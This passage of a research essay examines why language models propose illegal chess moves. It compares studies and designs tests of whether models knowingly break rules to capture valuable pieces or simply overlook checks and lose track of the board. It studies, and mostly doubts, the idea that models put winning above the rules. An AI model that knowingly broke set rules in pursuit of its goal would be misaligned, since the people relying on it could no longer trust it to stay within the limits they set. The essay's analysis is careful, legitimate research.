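| Rook | 16.7% | 16.6% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Bishop | 15.0% | 12.4% | 0.35% | 63.13% |
| Knight | 16.7% | 14.9% | 0.15% | 29.01% |
| Queen | 12.1% | 10.4% | 2.04% | 38.13% |
| King | 12.5% | 12.8% | 0.10% | 1.38% |

The GPT-2 versions trained on less text still moved each piece about as often as people do, even when most of their bishop moves were illegal. GPT-2 evidently needed far less text to learn what people tend to play than to learn the rules. So if a model's illegal moves show human-looking preferences, imitation alone could explain those preferences.

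A rook's move always keeps either the letter or the number of its square, while a bishop's move changes both. Feldman and Bucchiarone suggest that this makes the bishop's pattern harder to infer. On this explanation, the gap between bishop and rook errors depends on how hard each pattern is to learn from text, not on the value of what the bishop might capture.

The study's legality test checked only whether a piece of that kind can move that way, so it did not detect blocked paths or exposed kings. Piece frequency is also a crude measure of habit, and the study did not cover captures.

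### When the king is in check

Many illegal moves in the study by Pleiss and colleagues came in positions where the side to move was in check. There were 270 such positions among the 500 in the scattered set, but only 17 in the random-move set and 2 in the familiar set. Depending on the model, those 270 positions accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in the scattered set.

The 97% figure is for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Its error rates work out to about 59 illegal moves in the 270 positions with a check and 2 in the 230 without one. Strange arrangements of pieces rarely led it to make illegal moves when its king was not in check.

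Familiarity probably still mattered to the model. It made no illegal moves in the 17 random-move positions with a check, which would happen only about 1.5% of the time at its scattered-set failure rate of 21.9%. But checks may simply be harder to answer when the pieces are scattered. Models that reason little did worse in unfamiliar positions even without a check. In positions without one, GPT-4o's share of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the random-move set to 51.7% in the scattered set.

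These results don't particularly suggest that the models pursue an objective. Most moves are illegal when a player is in check, whatever their purpose, so a model that ignores the check will usually break the rules even with an ordinary move. Habit could contribute if a model learned to respond to checks by relying on the plus sign that marks them in game records, because a FEN string has no such mark. Pleiss and colleagues presented the board only as FEN, so they could not test this.

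### A promotion and a capture

An illegal move can look purposeful. In one scattered position, White is in check and has a pawn on b7, one step from the last rank, where it would become another piece, usually a queen. Stockfish moves the king to b6, after which Black cannot stop the pawn. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn immediately, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning played Nxd4+, a knight capture that gives check. Both moves were illegal because they left White's king in check.

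GPT-3.5 had the right plan but played it one move too early. One possible explanation, though perhaps too simple, is that it prioritised getting a queen over its king's safety, and that GPT-5 did the same with a capture. The following invented position has the same features and is easier to analyse.

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . P . . . . . .
6  . . . . k . . .
5  . . . . . . . r
4  . . . q . . . .
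3  . N . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . K
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black's rook on h5 gives check down the file, and White's only legal move is king to g2. A player who takes the queen with the knight instead may have noticed the check and wanted the queen anyway. A careful player who had overlooked the rook would make the same move, because without the rook it is legal and wins easily. So would someone who takes queens by reflex, since players who can take a queen with check rarely do anything else. The promotion is just as ambiguous, because in game records a pawn on the seventh rank with an empty square ahead of it very often promotes.

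GPT-4o answered the original position with b7g7+, which moves the pawn sideways across the board. A rook could move like that, so GPT-4o may have been wrong about which piece stood on b7.

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 also chose a knight capture, but on d6, which ended the check. The move was legal but terrible, because a queen check then lets Black stop the pawn. Since GPT-5 still captured a piece, the result suggests that its mistake with minimal reasoning was missing the check, rather than giving too much weight to winning a piece. But this is only one position, and a player choosing legal moves at random also picked the capture on d6.

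Marcus describes a similar case from a game by OpenAI's o3. Playing White, o3 tried to capture a knight on d7 with a pawn, giving check, but the pawn could not legally move because it was shielding White's king from Black's queen. The capture would have won a valuable piece, and o3 could have missed the queen's line of attack.

### Illegal outputs that are not illegal moves

Single cases can't settle whether illegal moves aim at valuable pieces or follow habit. Counting the captures among many illegal moves can also go badly wrong, as the lists in Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) show.

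Acher, a computer scientist in France, had GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct play 439 games against Stockfish by continuing a PGN record. He stopped each game at the first output that was not a legal move, which happened in 70 games. These outputs were:

- 49 times "1-0", the notation for a win by White, and 4 times the fragment "1-"
- 6 promotions without the new piece, such as "gxh8=", where "gxh8=Q" would probably have been legal
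- 5 beginnings of a written comment
- 6 readable moves that the rules forbid

Only the last 6, or about one in 3,800 moves, are illegal in the ordinary sense. Three of those 6 were captures, and one of the three was a pawn taking another pawn of its own side. If we also counted the unfinished promotions, 9 of 12 illegal moves would be captures.

The games against an opponent that moved at random are even more misleading. In 61 games, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produced 16 outputs that were not legal moves. Three were comments, and the other 13 were unfinished promotions, all of them captures. A program that searched the list for the letter x would count all the model's illegal moves as captures, although the model never named a forbidden move. The promotions may have been unfinished because a capture that promotes is among the longest moves in SAN and Acher allowed only five or six tokens per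 answer, though he found that raising the limit did not help much.

The "1-0" outputs also look purposeful. The model was playing Black in all but one of those games, so it seemed to be resigning, and Stockfish evaluated 44 of 48 such positions as clearly lost. Acher thinks the output was an accident of text completion that still reflected an accurate assessment of the position. The header of his prompt already gave the result as 1-0, which is another reason to suspect text completion.

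GPT-4's list of illegal outputs is cleaner because Acher's program completed the model's pawn promotions automatically. In 94 games against Stockfish, GPT-4 produced 30 illegal outputs, one of which was the word "Checkmate!". Of the other 29, 15 (52%) were written as captures.

Captures were over-represented among GPT-4's illegal moves. Stockfish starts each game with 15 pieces and pawns that can be captured, so GPT-4 could have made at most 1,410 captures in 94 games. It made about 4,500 moves, so captures made up at most 31% of its legal moves. The real share must have been far lower, because GPT-4 lost nearly every game, and to reach 31% it would have had to capture everything except Stockfish's king in all of them. Even at 31%, 15 or more captures among 29 illegal moves would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

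This is the most favourable evidence in these lists for the objective-driven explanation, but the moves being compared come from different positions. Mistakes may be more common in the middle of an exchange, when any player would consider capturing. GPT-4's illegal moves against the random opponent support this suspicion. Of the 18 readable ones, 12 were captures, possibly just because an opponent who moves at random leaves more pieces to take.

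GPT-4 moved its king in 12 of the 29 illegal moves against Stockfish, and 6 of those 12 were captures. In the human games that Feldman and Bucchiarone counted, only one move in eight was a king move. The king is the one piece that may not capture a defended piece, so a model that overlooks the defender will make illegal king captures even without a strong preference for capturing.

*A chess game against GPT-4* describes an amateur's game in which GPT-4 proposed an illegal capture on c4 with its king. When its opponent asked for a correction, it proposed moving the king to d5 and b6, which were also illegal. The only legal move was king to c6. If GPT-4 had been pursuing the piece on c4, we might expect it to try another way of taking it. Instead it kept proposing king moves, like a player who knew that the king had to move but not which squares were safe.

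### Strange openings and short games

Acher's experiments also produced a result that habit does not easily explain. He started 73 games with ten random moves, to reach positions unlike those in any opening book, and then had GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct continue against Stockfish. The model proposed an illegal move in only 2 of these games, compared with 6 of the 439 games with normal openings, and there are too few cases for the difference to be meaningful.

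A model that could only name moves common in similar games should have done much worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct must have learned something more general, at least about following the pieces through a game record. Pleiss and colleagues also tested positions that arose from random moves, and found that 82.4% of the moves from the chat version of GPT-3.5 were illegal. The two studies used different models, and they also presented the positions differently. Acher supplied a game record from the first move on, whereas Pleiss and colleagues supplied a FEN string. Familiarity with the kind of text may matter more than familiarity with the position.

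A player can also provoke illegal moves almost immediately. Marcus quotes Acher's report that he forced o3 into illegal moves after four and six moves. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher then did the same to both versions of GPT-5 with a simple sequence of four moves. He had set out to provoke an illegal move and calls the sequence a very specific example, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 makes illegal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made none in the 1,000 familiar and random-move positions.

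Four moves into a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so the model has little to lose track of. Habit could explain an illegal move that early if the game resembles a well-known opening except for one detail that makes the usual reply illegal. An experimenter could test this by changing that detail back to match the opening. If the model gives the same reply, which is now legal, it was probably following the opening out of habit.

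### Comparing captures with the captures available

A fair test of whether illegal moves aim at valuable pieces must compare the illegal moves with both the model's own legal moves in similar positions and the available pseudo-legal moves. Pseudo-legal moves obey the rules for how each piece moves and what blocks it, but may leave the king under attack.

In the invented position above, White has 13 pseudo-legal moves. The king has three, the knight has six, and the pawn has four because it can promote to any of four pieces. Only king to g2 is legal. One of the other 12 moves captures the queen, so a model that picked among them at random would take the queen 8% of the time.

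For a whole set of positions, let M be the number in which the model chose a move that was illegal only because of check. In the i-th of them, let nᵢ be the number of such moves available and cᵢ the number of those that capture something. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model's move was a capture and 0 if not. Then

excess = (1/M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ/nᵢ)

If a model captures in 40 of 100 positions where a blind choice would capture in 10, the excess is 0.30. To account for value, an analyst can score each move by the usual points for the piece it captures (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) instead of scoring every capture as 1 and every other move as 0. In the invented position, a blind choice wins 9/12, or 0.75, points on average, while taking the queen wins 9. The program should identify captures from the board, not from the letter x in the notation, and should separately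 count impossible captures, such as f3e5 with no knight on f3.

An excess near zero would count against the objective-driven explanation, at least the version about valuable pieces. A large excess would rule out blind choice but little else, because a model that follows habit or has missed the check would also take a queen when it seemed possible. If the model takes a queen equally often when the capture is legal, its illegal captures need no special explanation.

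A stricter test would check whether models make illegal moves more often when such a move would capture a valuable piece. In the invented position, an experimenter could replace the black queen with a bishop. The bishop also guards g1, so the legal and pseudo-legal moves stay the same and only the value of the capture falls. If the model finds the legal king move much more often against the bishop, the queen was part of the reason for the error. A model that had missed the rook should fail about equally often, since every move but one is illegal either way. Habit could still produce a difference, because players are more likely to take a queen than a bishop, so a positive result would also need to be tested with a different objective.

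Neither Pleiss and colleagues nor Acher made these comparisons. The first two need no new games, because Pleiss and colleagues have published their data. They collected answers from six model configurations for each of the 270 scattered positions with a check. GPT-3.5 made about 268 illegal moves there, enough to estimate the share of captures to within about 6 percentage points. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made about 59, which would give a margin of about 13 points.

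Each reply also contains the move in UCI notation, which identifies the piece, and a short justification. The justifications could reveal that the model misplaced a piece or overlooked a check. They are weaker evidence of motive, because the required format put the move before the justification, and a model that has already named a capture may cite the captured piece's value regardless of why it chose the move. The data also cannot show whether a model would choose the same capture again, because the prompt asked for one move per position.

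## What changes when the model is given rules, reminders or a list of legal moves

Counting captures leaves several explanations possible because it only describes what a model did. An experimenter can rule out some of them by changing the information in the prompt, keeping the position the same, and seeing which illegal moves disappear.

A list of legal moves is the most informative addition. In the invented position from the previous section, a rook gives check to White's king on h1, and White's knight on b3 seems able to take the queen on d4. The list has one entry, h1g2. A model can copy this move even if it hasn't learned the rule about check, has misplaced the rook, or has learned the rule but failed to apply it. A model that recognises the rule but puts capturing the queen ahead of following it may still answer b3d4.

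A large improvement is therefore weak evidence about which of the first three causes produced the illegal moves. It does limit how many of them could have come from the model knowingly breaking a rule, provided the list doesn't also weaken the model's pursuit of its goal.

### Legal moves with and without the list

*ChessArena* tested models on 1,000 positions from games that language models had played. Each prompt gave the position as a FEN string, with or without the legal moves in UCI notation. It also included an instruction to follow the rules and a reminder of how each piece moves, which left out blocked paths and check.

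When the prompt contained no earlier moves, GPT-4.1 named a legal move in 68.4% of positions without a list of legal moves and in 98.2% with one. The list thus removed about 94% of its failures. If the model would still override the rules when given a list, overriding explains at most 6% of the failures that occurred without one.

Some of those failures were probably unreadable replies. *ChessArena* reports illegal moves and unreadable replies separately for full games, in which a model could retry five times. The last two columns below, calculated from its figures, leave out unreadable replies.

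| Model | Unreadable, no list | Unreadable, list | Illegal share of readable moves, no list | Illegal share of readable moves, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 5.0% | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5% | 31.8% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 16.9% | 2.1% | 10.5% | 0.3% |

The games with and without the list contained different positions, so this comparison is rougher than the one on fixed positions. Even so, the list cut readable illegal moves by more than 90% for all four models.

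The list also changed how the models played, which makes the 6% limit less certain. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of 1,008 chess puzzles without the list but only 7.2% with it, although the list can only rule out wrong answers. The researchers noticed that models often stopped analysing once they had a list. After 1 e4 c5 2 Nf3 d6 3 d4 cxd4, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B answered e4e5 immediately when it had the list. Without the list, it compared five candidate moves and chose f1c4, a better move. If a model does less analysis of how to win, it may also be less likely to try an illegal capture, so the list could remove some overriding along with the ordinary mistakes.

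### A list helps even when the model has lost the board

In *ChessArena*'s "blindfold" mode, the model sees only the moves, one message at a time, and has to work out the position itself. *ChessArena* tested whether two reasoning models could write out the board in 100 such positions. DeepSeek-R1 got 5 right and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, from the Chinese company ByteDance, got 1. The test was strict, since the models had to produce a whole FEN string, which includes the move number, and they often got that number wrong. But some failures were severe, such as a reply in which Doubao kept repeating the same two knight moves.

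Giving these two models a list of legal moves raised the share of blindfold positions in which they named a legal move from 44.6% to 94.7% for the first and from 43.6% to 97.8% for the second. They could evidently choose a legal move from the list without an accurate picture of the whole board, so success with a list is weak evidence that a model can track where the pieces are.

The reasoning models failed more often later in the game. In blindfold play, DeepSeek-R1's legal moves came after 72 conversation turns on average and its failures after 112. For GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, both averages were 94. The gap for DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with it tracking the board less accurately as the move record grows. The equal averages for GPT-4.1 don't show that it tracked long games well, because it may have been guessing throughout.

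When a model is given the FEN string, mistakes about where the pieces are explain fewer of its illegal moves. GPT-4.1 correctly named the piece on a given square, or recognised that the square was empty, in 98% of 200 questions, but about 11% of the moves it listed for those pieces were illegal. That figure may understate the problem, because 56 of the questions concerned empty squares or the opponent's pieces, for which the right answer was an empty list.

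GPT-4.1's failure rate when choosing a move was higher still, at around 30%. Choosing from the whole board gives it more chances to go wrong, and it may also check less carefully. Searching for good moves may also make mistakes more likely. Suppose a model considers ten moves, one of which is illegal, and believes all ten are legal. A random choice would be illegal 10% of the time. If the illegal move seems to win a piece that no legal move can win, a model looking for the best move will choose it far more often. Having an objective could therefore lead a model to propose more illegal moves without knowingly breaking a rule.

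### Crowded boards and positions with few legal moves

*ChessArena* also found that illegal attempts were less common with fewer pieces on the board. They fell from 5.5% of attempts with more than about 24 pieces to 3.1% with 12 to 24 and 1.6% with fewer than 12. The researchers attribute this to endgames being simpler.

Differences in how long games lasted probably matter too. DeepSeek-V3 lost 14 games without the list, all by forfeit and at move 11 on average, while its drawn games with the list averaged 87 moves. Late positions therefore come disproportionately from games with the list. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, which never included a list in its prompts, illegal moves became more common as games went on.

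The number of legal moves gives a less regular pattern:

| Legal moves available | Illegal attempts |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 2.7% |
| 10 to 20 | 2.1% |
| 20 to 30 | 2.8% |
| More than 30 | 4.8% |

A model that picked arbitrarily from plausible-looking moves should fail most often when few of them are legal. The slightly higher failure rate in positions with the fewest legal moves may reflect this, since a player in check usually has few. But the rate is highest in positions with the most legal moves. This counts somewhat against arbitrary choice as the main cause, though the table combines many models and both kinds of prompt.

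### The figure for Claude Opus

*ChessBench*, the summary of chessbench.ai written by Claude, reports that a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. This comparison is often quoted, but it lacks a clear source. The summary cites the site's rankings for coherence, Elo and accuracy, none of which compares results with and without a list. It doesn't give the version of Claude Opus, the number of positions or the prompt.

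Another reason for caution about the summary is that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote it after jonathan had repeatedly challenged its objections to his view that language models play chess badly (jonathan, 2026, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*).

Both rates, 8% without a list of legal moves and 73% with one, are also oddly low. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than 8% without a list in the familiar and random-move positions of Pleiss and colleagues, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 99.6% with a list in *ChessArena*. A model that still fails 27% of the time when given the legal moves may be having trouble with the required format. Until the underlying data are available, both rates are weak evidence about any cause.

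The summary describes the improvement as a decisive test of its thesis that the model fails to keep track of the board, but then acknowledges that the model might instead be unable to work out the legal moves. The blindfold results show that this caveat is correct.

### Illegal moves with the list in view

*LLM Chess* makes the list of legal moves optional. On each turn, the model can get the board, get the list, or make a move. It has up to ten exchanges per turn and loses the game after three responses in a row without a valid action. After an illegal move, the program returns an error message with the rejected move and the position as a FEN string.

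Across 76 models, *LLM Chess* counted an average of 122.7 unreadable actions and 74.9 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. Unreadable actions were often long comments in which the program could find no valid command. Counting both as rule-breaking would more than double the measured rate.

Some models asked for the legal moves, received them, and then named a move that wasn't among them. The researchers call these moves hallucinations, but the term doesn't explain why they happen. They don't report how many of the 74.9 came after the model had seen the list, so the figure can't be compared with GPT-4.1's 1.7%.

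Some models played worse when they had to ask for the list of legal moves. Counting a draw as half a win, OpenAI's o4-mini at low reasoning effort scored 73.3% against a random opponent when it had to ask, and 93.3% when every prompt included the list. Removing access to the list lowered its score from 95.0% to 86.7% when it saw the board as a FEN string, and lowered Grok 3 Mini's from 63.3% to 36.7%. Each score covers only 30 games and measures game results rather than the legality of the moves.

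Several things could explain why a model still proposes some illegal moves when it has a list of legal ones. It may copy an entry incorrectly or combine the start of one entry with the end of another. A common move may be so probable that the model outputs it even though it isn't on the list. The model may also detect that a capture is missing from the list and still output it.

The pattern across models doesn't support the last possibility. Given *ChessArena*'s list of legal moves, Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a small ByteDance model for programming, played legal moves only 59.3% of the time, compared with 99.6% for o3. Seed-Coder chose one of the engine's top three moves in 8.5% of positions, compared with 14.8% for a player choosing randomly from the legal moves. It could still have been trying to capture pieces and doing it badly, but it seems more likely that it had trouble with the task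 itself.

An experimenter could test whether the model overrides a list of legal moves by telling it that only listed moves are allowed and then leaving one legal move off the list. In half of the trials the missing move would capture a queen, and in the other half it would be an equally common quiet move. If the model departs from the list through copying errors, it should rarely play either missing move. If it does so out of habit, it should play both, and if it is strongly driven to win the queen, it should play mainly the capture.

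### Stating the rules and reporting mistakes

In 2023, ChatGPT played worse when given a summary of the rules, and it kept trying new illegal moves when given a list of its earlier illegal attempts. Feedback from a program that checks each move worked better in at least one later study.

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested two general-purpose models with three billion parameters each, OpenLLaMa and RedPajama, on 600 positions from puzzles with a forced checkmate. In one version of the test, each model had up to ten independent tries. In another, a program rejected moves that were illegal or failed to improve the position, and told the model why before it tried again. The table shows how often each model gave at least one readable, legal move.

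| Model | One try | Ten tries | Ten tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMa | 5.5% | 51.5% | 81.3% |
| RedPajama | 19.3% | 50.8% | 95.3% |

The relevant comparison is between the last two columns, because ten tries alone give a model many more chances. If tries were independent and equally likely to produce a legal move, RedPajama's chance per try would have risen from about 7% to 26%.

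Being told about a mistake should help a model that overlooked a rule, but the feedback may only have shown these models what a chess move looks like. They also often failed by giving no readable move, and Tang counts both kinds of failure together. ChessGPT, a version of RedPajama with further training on chess games and writing, gave a legal move within ten tries in 99.5% of positions without feedback and 98.3% with it.

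Tang also trained a much smaller model, KinGPT, only on positions paired with their best moves. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions gave legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for one trained on games between chess engines. The first version seems to have relied on habit, since the test also consisted of puzzles. But the second version had only 54,681 positions to learn from, which alone could explain its failures.

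### Conversation or game record

In 2023 and 2024, the format of the prompt seemed to matter more than the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was far more reliable when continuing a game record than the chat models of the time. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), which gave chat models 1,000 puzzles, GPT-4 made illegal moves in 18.3% of them, GPT-4o in 12.7% and Claude 3 Opus in 46.4%. *LLM Chess* notes that reports of surprisingly good play, including by Acher and the blogger Dynomight in 2024, often relied on a few models completing game records.

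The objective-driven explanation is only one possible reason for this gap. A chat prompt often includes an instruction to win, whereas a game record only has to be continued. But the two kinds of model are also trained differently, and the game record gives every move played so far in a familiar notation.

Without a legal-move list, GPT-4.1's legal-move rate in *ChessArena* was 68.4% with no move history, 70.2% with the earlier moves in UCI notation, and 75.4% with them in PGN. Familiar notation therefore helped, but far less than a legal-move list did.

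When the models had no list of legal moves, replacing the FEN string with a conversation of moves raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's legal-move rate from 68.4% to 77.3% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 82.5% to 44.6%. In its replies, DeepSeek-R1 tried to rebuild the board and often failed.

Several models that didn't reason at length, including GPT-4.1, usually moved the same piece as on their previous turn. For instance, after moving its bishop to h3, GPT-4.1 replied with only h3e6, which moves the bishop again. A piece the model has just moved is probably still on its new square, so the model can produce legal moves this way with little knowledge of the rest of the board.

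The format gap has since narrowed. When the best chat models of late 2026 reason before answering, they are about as reliable as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

### Changing what the model wants

Lists, rules and feedback change the information a model has about its options. Under the objective-driven explanation, illegal moves should change when the objective does, even if the position stays the same.

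*ChessArena* changed the objective by using rewards to further train a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned from good examples of chess reasoning. A reply received 0.6 for one of the engine's top moves, 0.3 for any legal move and 0.1 for the right format. When the prompt included the list of legal moves, the share of top moves rose from 23.4% to 40.2% after this training, but the share of legal moves fell from 96.9% to 92.9%.

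Training the model to choose good moves thus more than doubled how often it failed to give a legal one on single positions with the list. This increase fits the objective-driven explanation, but without the list the same training raised the legal-move rate from 66.3% to 87.6%. In full games with the list, the share of illegal attempts fell from 2.3% to 0.2%. The extra failures on single positions may have been unreadable replies, since the model's answers grew longer during training. The rewards also never put winning in conflict with the rules, because every top move was legal.

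Tang came closer to the test by changing only the prompt. In one version, a sentence before each puzzle announced how many moves the side to move needed to force checkmate. The position and the task were the same, but the model now knew that a win was available. The share of readable, legal replies on a single try changed as follows:

| Model | Normal prompt | Checkmate announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMa | 5.5% | 20.0% |
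| RedPajama | 19.3% | 3.1% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3% | 66.3% |

ChessGPT-Chat's result matches the objective-driven explanation's prediction. It found slightly more of the best moves, 25.8% instead of 21.3%, but gave fewer legal ones. OpenLLaMa's result changed strongly in the opposite direction, however, and Tang concludes that the models are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The test had no neutral sentence of similar length for comparison, and the announcement made the existing goal seem closer instead of replacing it with another.

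A better test would use the prompt to change a piece's value. The experimenter would choose positions in which capturing a queen is tempting but illegal, and tell the model either that capturing a queen earns ten points or that it loses ten points. Unlike removing the queen, this would leave the legal moves, the check and the FEN string unchanged.

The experimenter would also give the model the same instructions in positions where it can legally capture the queen, to check that the instructions change its objective. If they change how often it makes the legal capture, the experimenter can then measure how often it tries the illegal capture in the other positions, and how often it makes any illegal move there.

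If the illegal captures disappear when they lose points but other illegal moves replace them, the objective determines the target, while something else, such as a missed check, causes the rule-breaking. If the model instead finds a legal move more often, the incentive to take the queen was part of the reason it failed. This second result would be most convincing in positions where the model correctly identified the check when asked separately, because a model that hasn't noticed the check might find the legal move by luck once taking the queen is less attractive.

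A third instruction, changing the value of a piece that no move can capture, would show how much the unusual wording alone affects the rate of illegal moves. If the prize raised that rate from 20% to 30%, about 290 positions under each instruction would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

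## Overlooking a rule and knowingly breaking it

If offering points for a queen made a model propose more illegal captures, the model might be looking less carefully for a check, or it might detect the check and propose the capture anyway. Kuo and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations. They write that a model with a strong aim may "overlook" the rules, and they describe ChatGPT's problem as poor self-regulation, which could mean either.

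In the position from the first diagram, Black's queen on e5 gives check and the pawn push d2d4 is illegal. A model could come to propose it in any of these ways:

- It does not know that a player must answer a check. It should then get the rule wrong when asked, and break it in dull positions as readily as in tempting ones.
- It knows the rule but fails to apply it. To show this, an experimenter has to find that the model calls d2d4 illegal when asked about that move in that position, yet proposes it when asked to play.
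- It recognises that the rule forbids d2d4 and proposes it anyway, because attacking the queen matters more to it. This requires evidence that the model had recognised the problem when it chose the move, and that it would have obeyed the rule if the queen had been worth less.

### What reciting the rules shows

ChatGPT recited the rules correctly, so simple ignorance did not cause its illegal moves. But the recital does not show whether ChatGPT overlooked the rules or knowingly broke them, or whether it could have applied them if it had tried.

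Stating a rule and using it are separate abilities in language models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to classify, produce or edit examples of concepts they had defined correctly. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a model playing a puzzle game planned its route with a rule that contradicted some of its own measurements. Chess rules are especially easy to recite because they appear in so many texts. But to apply the rule about check, whose wording never changes, a player has to work out which moves it forbids in each new position.

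A better test is whether a model that plays illegal moves can work out legal ones when that is the whole task. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) gave models 400 drawn boards and asked for the best move without giving them a list of legal moves. In a separate task, they asked the models to list every legal move of one piece. The score for that task is the number of moves on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them.

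| Model | Chose a legal move | Listing score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct | 8% | 0.26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 0.96 |

The models that most often failed to choose a legal move were also the worst at listing legal moves. Qwen and Llama probably could not use the rules reliably even when they tried, so there is little need to suppose that they knowingly broke them. The remaining 6% of gpt-oss-120b's answers are better candidates for overlooked rules, because the model could usually list legal moves when asked, though some of those answers may have been unreadable.

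Legal play doesn't prove a grasp of the rules either. Dionisopoulos and colleagues rewarded one version of Qwen only for its choice of moves. Its share of legal moves rose from 34% to 82%, while its listing score fell from 0.26 to 0.17. By then, 55% of its moves were edge-pawn advances or small shuffles of the king or a rook, which are usually legal.

### Goal neglect

People also fail to follow rules they can state. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call this "goal neglect" and define it as disregarding a task requirement that one has understood and remembered. The person feels as though the requirement has slipped their mind. Goal neglect is extremely common after frontal lobe damage, but it also occurs in healthy people, especially when a task is new, gives little feedback about errors, and makes several demands at once.

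In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) later measured how often this happens. They gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each. The rules determined which key to press for each display, and a new display appeared about every two seconds. Before starting, participants had to say correctly how they would respond to every kind of display. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a participant got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, which happened in 28% of cases. In 65% of those cases, the participant could still state the rule correctly at the end.

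ChatGPT's behaviour resembles this in some ways. In the baseline games it received no feedback about its errors, and a legal move has to satisfy several requirements at once. Duncan and colleagues also report that people neglect a rule more often when the instructions contain more rules, even if they know they won't need the others. ChatGPT similarly played worse when its prompt included a summary of the rules. But ChatGPT already knew those rules, whereas Duncan's participants were learning new ones. An equally long passage about something else might have done as much harm, but Kuo and colleagues did not test this.

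The comparison with goal neglect fits less well in other respects. If weak feedback encourages neglect, telling ChatGPT which of its attempts were illegal should have helped, but its runs of illegal attempts got longer. Duncan's participants also had to show that they knew what to do in each situation, whereas Kuo and colleagues only asked ChatGPT to recite the rules. Nobody established that ChatGPT knew how to apply the rules in the positions where it failed. It may have been able to recite them but not apply them, which would not be goal neglect.

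Even where the comparison holds, it gives the objective-driven explanation little support. Duncan and colleagues explain neglect as a failure to bring a requirement to bear on behaviour, and no stronger desire has to push the requirement aside. Another kind of human error is closer to the habit explanation. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* describes someone who turns on the computer to pay bills, sees the browser icon and starts answering emails. Psychologists call this a capture error, because a more practised action has replaced the intended one. (The name has nothing to do with capturing pieces.)

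### Illegal moves by people who know the rules

Kuo and colleagues' comparison with human players has some basis, because experienced players sometimes make illegal moves when a good result seems within reach. In *Clarification of illegal move (FIDE)*, a US Chess forum discussion, one contributor describes a player who is in check but gives "checkmate" with the queen instead of getting out of check. The contributor says this happens fairly often, either because the player is overeager or because the player has missed that a piece is pinned (it cannot move without exposing its own king). Overeagerness roughly matches the objective-driven explanation, while missing a pin is an ordinary oversight, but the move on the board looks the same in both cases.

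A game between Zagrebelny and Kayumov shows that an oversight can go against a player's wishes. *The Illegal Move That Wrecked A Chess Career* recounts that both players were very short of time when Black began what looked like a winning combination. White replied, lost on time and signed the score sheet. He realised only on his walk home that the combination had been illegal, because Black's king was in check when it began. Black's wish to win might explain why Black missed the check, but not why White did, since White stood to gain by noticing it. Time pressure and attention to the wrong part of the board are enough to explain both oversights.

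Human players can also be unsure of a rule. Zaragatski recounts in *the 7 most illegal chess moves of all time* that Korchnoi, during his 1974 match against Karpov, was no longer certain whether he could castle, so he asked the arbiter. The move was legal. This kind of doubt is a form of not knowing the rule, even though Korchnoi was one of the best players in the world.

The comparison with human thinking is plausible for a single illegal capture but poor for ChatGPT's games as a whole. Kuo and colleagues note that human players very rarely make illegal moves, whereas ChatGPT proposed them often. Occasional lapses by players who normally check whether a move is legal are weak evidence about a model that may not have been able to check reliably.

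### The analysis of fifty games

A person who makes an illegal move can say afterwards what they were trying to do. Chat models can also give reasons, and Kuo and colleagues examined some by hand. They picked 50 games at random from the version in which ChatGPT briefly explained its moves, and cut between 30% and 70% of the moves from each. They then asked ChatGPT to act as a skilful player and find Black's best move in the position that remained, and judged each reply in three ways:

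| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Did it suggest the move ChatGPT had actually played? | 9 of 50 |
| Was its analysis of the position correct? | 16 of 50 |
| Were all its suggestions among Stockfish's top four moves? | 39 of 50 |

Correct analysis and good suggestions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Only one split of the 50 games fits both that correlation and the totals. In that split, ChatGPT made good suggestions in 13 of the 16 games where its analysis was correct (81%) and in 26 of the 34 where it was wrong (76%).

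Kuo and colleagues conclude that the analysis did not influence the moves. Their stronger evidence is that ChatGPT usually named its move before explaining it. The correlation adds little support, because with only 50 games the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3.

An explanation given after a move could still describe the real reason for it, as a person's often does. The analysis doesn't test this. It compares the correctness of the reasons with the quality of the moves, but a player can choose a good move for a mistaken reason and report that reason honestly. It also covers suggested moves in general, not illegal ones specifically. If ChatGPT had written that it wanted to win a knight, we could not determine from these results whether that aim had produced the move.

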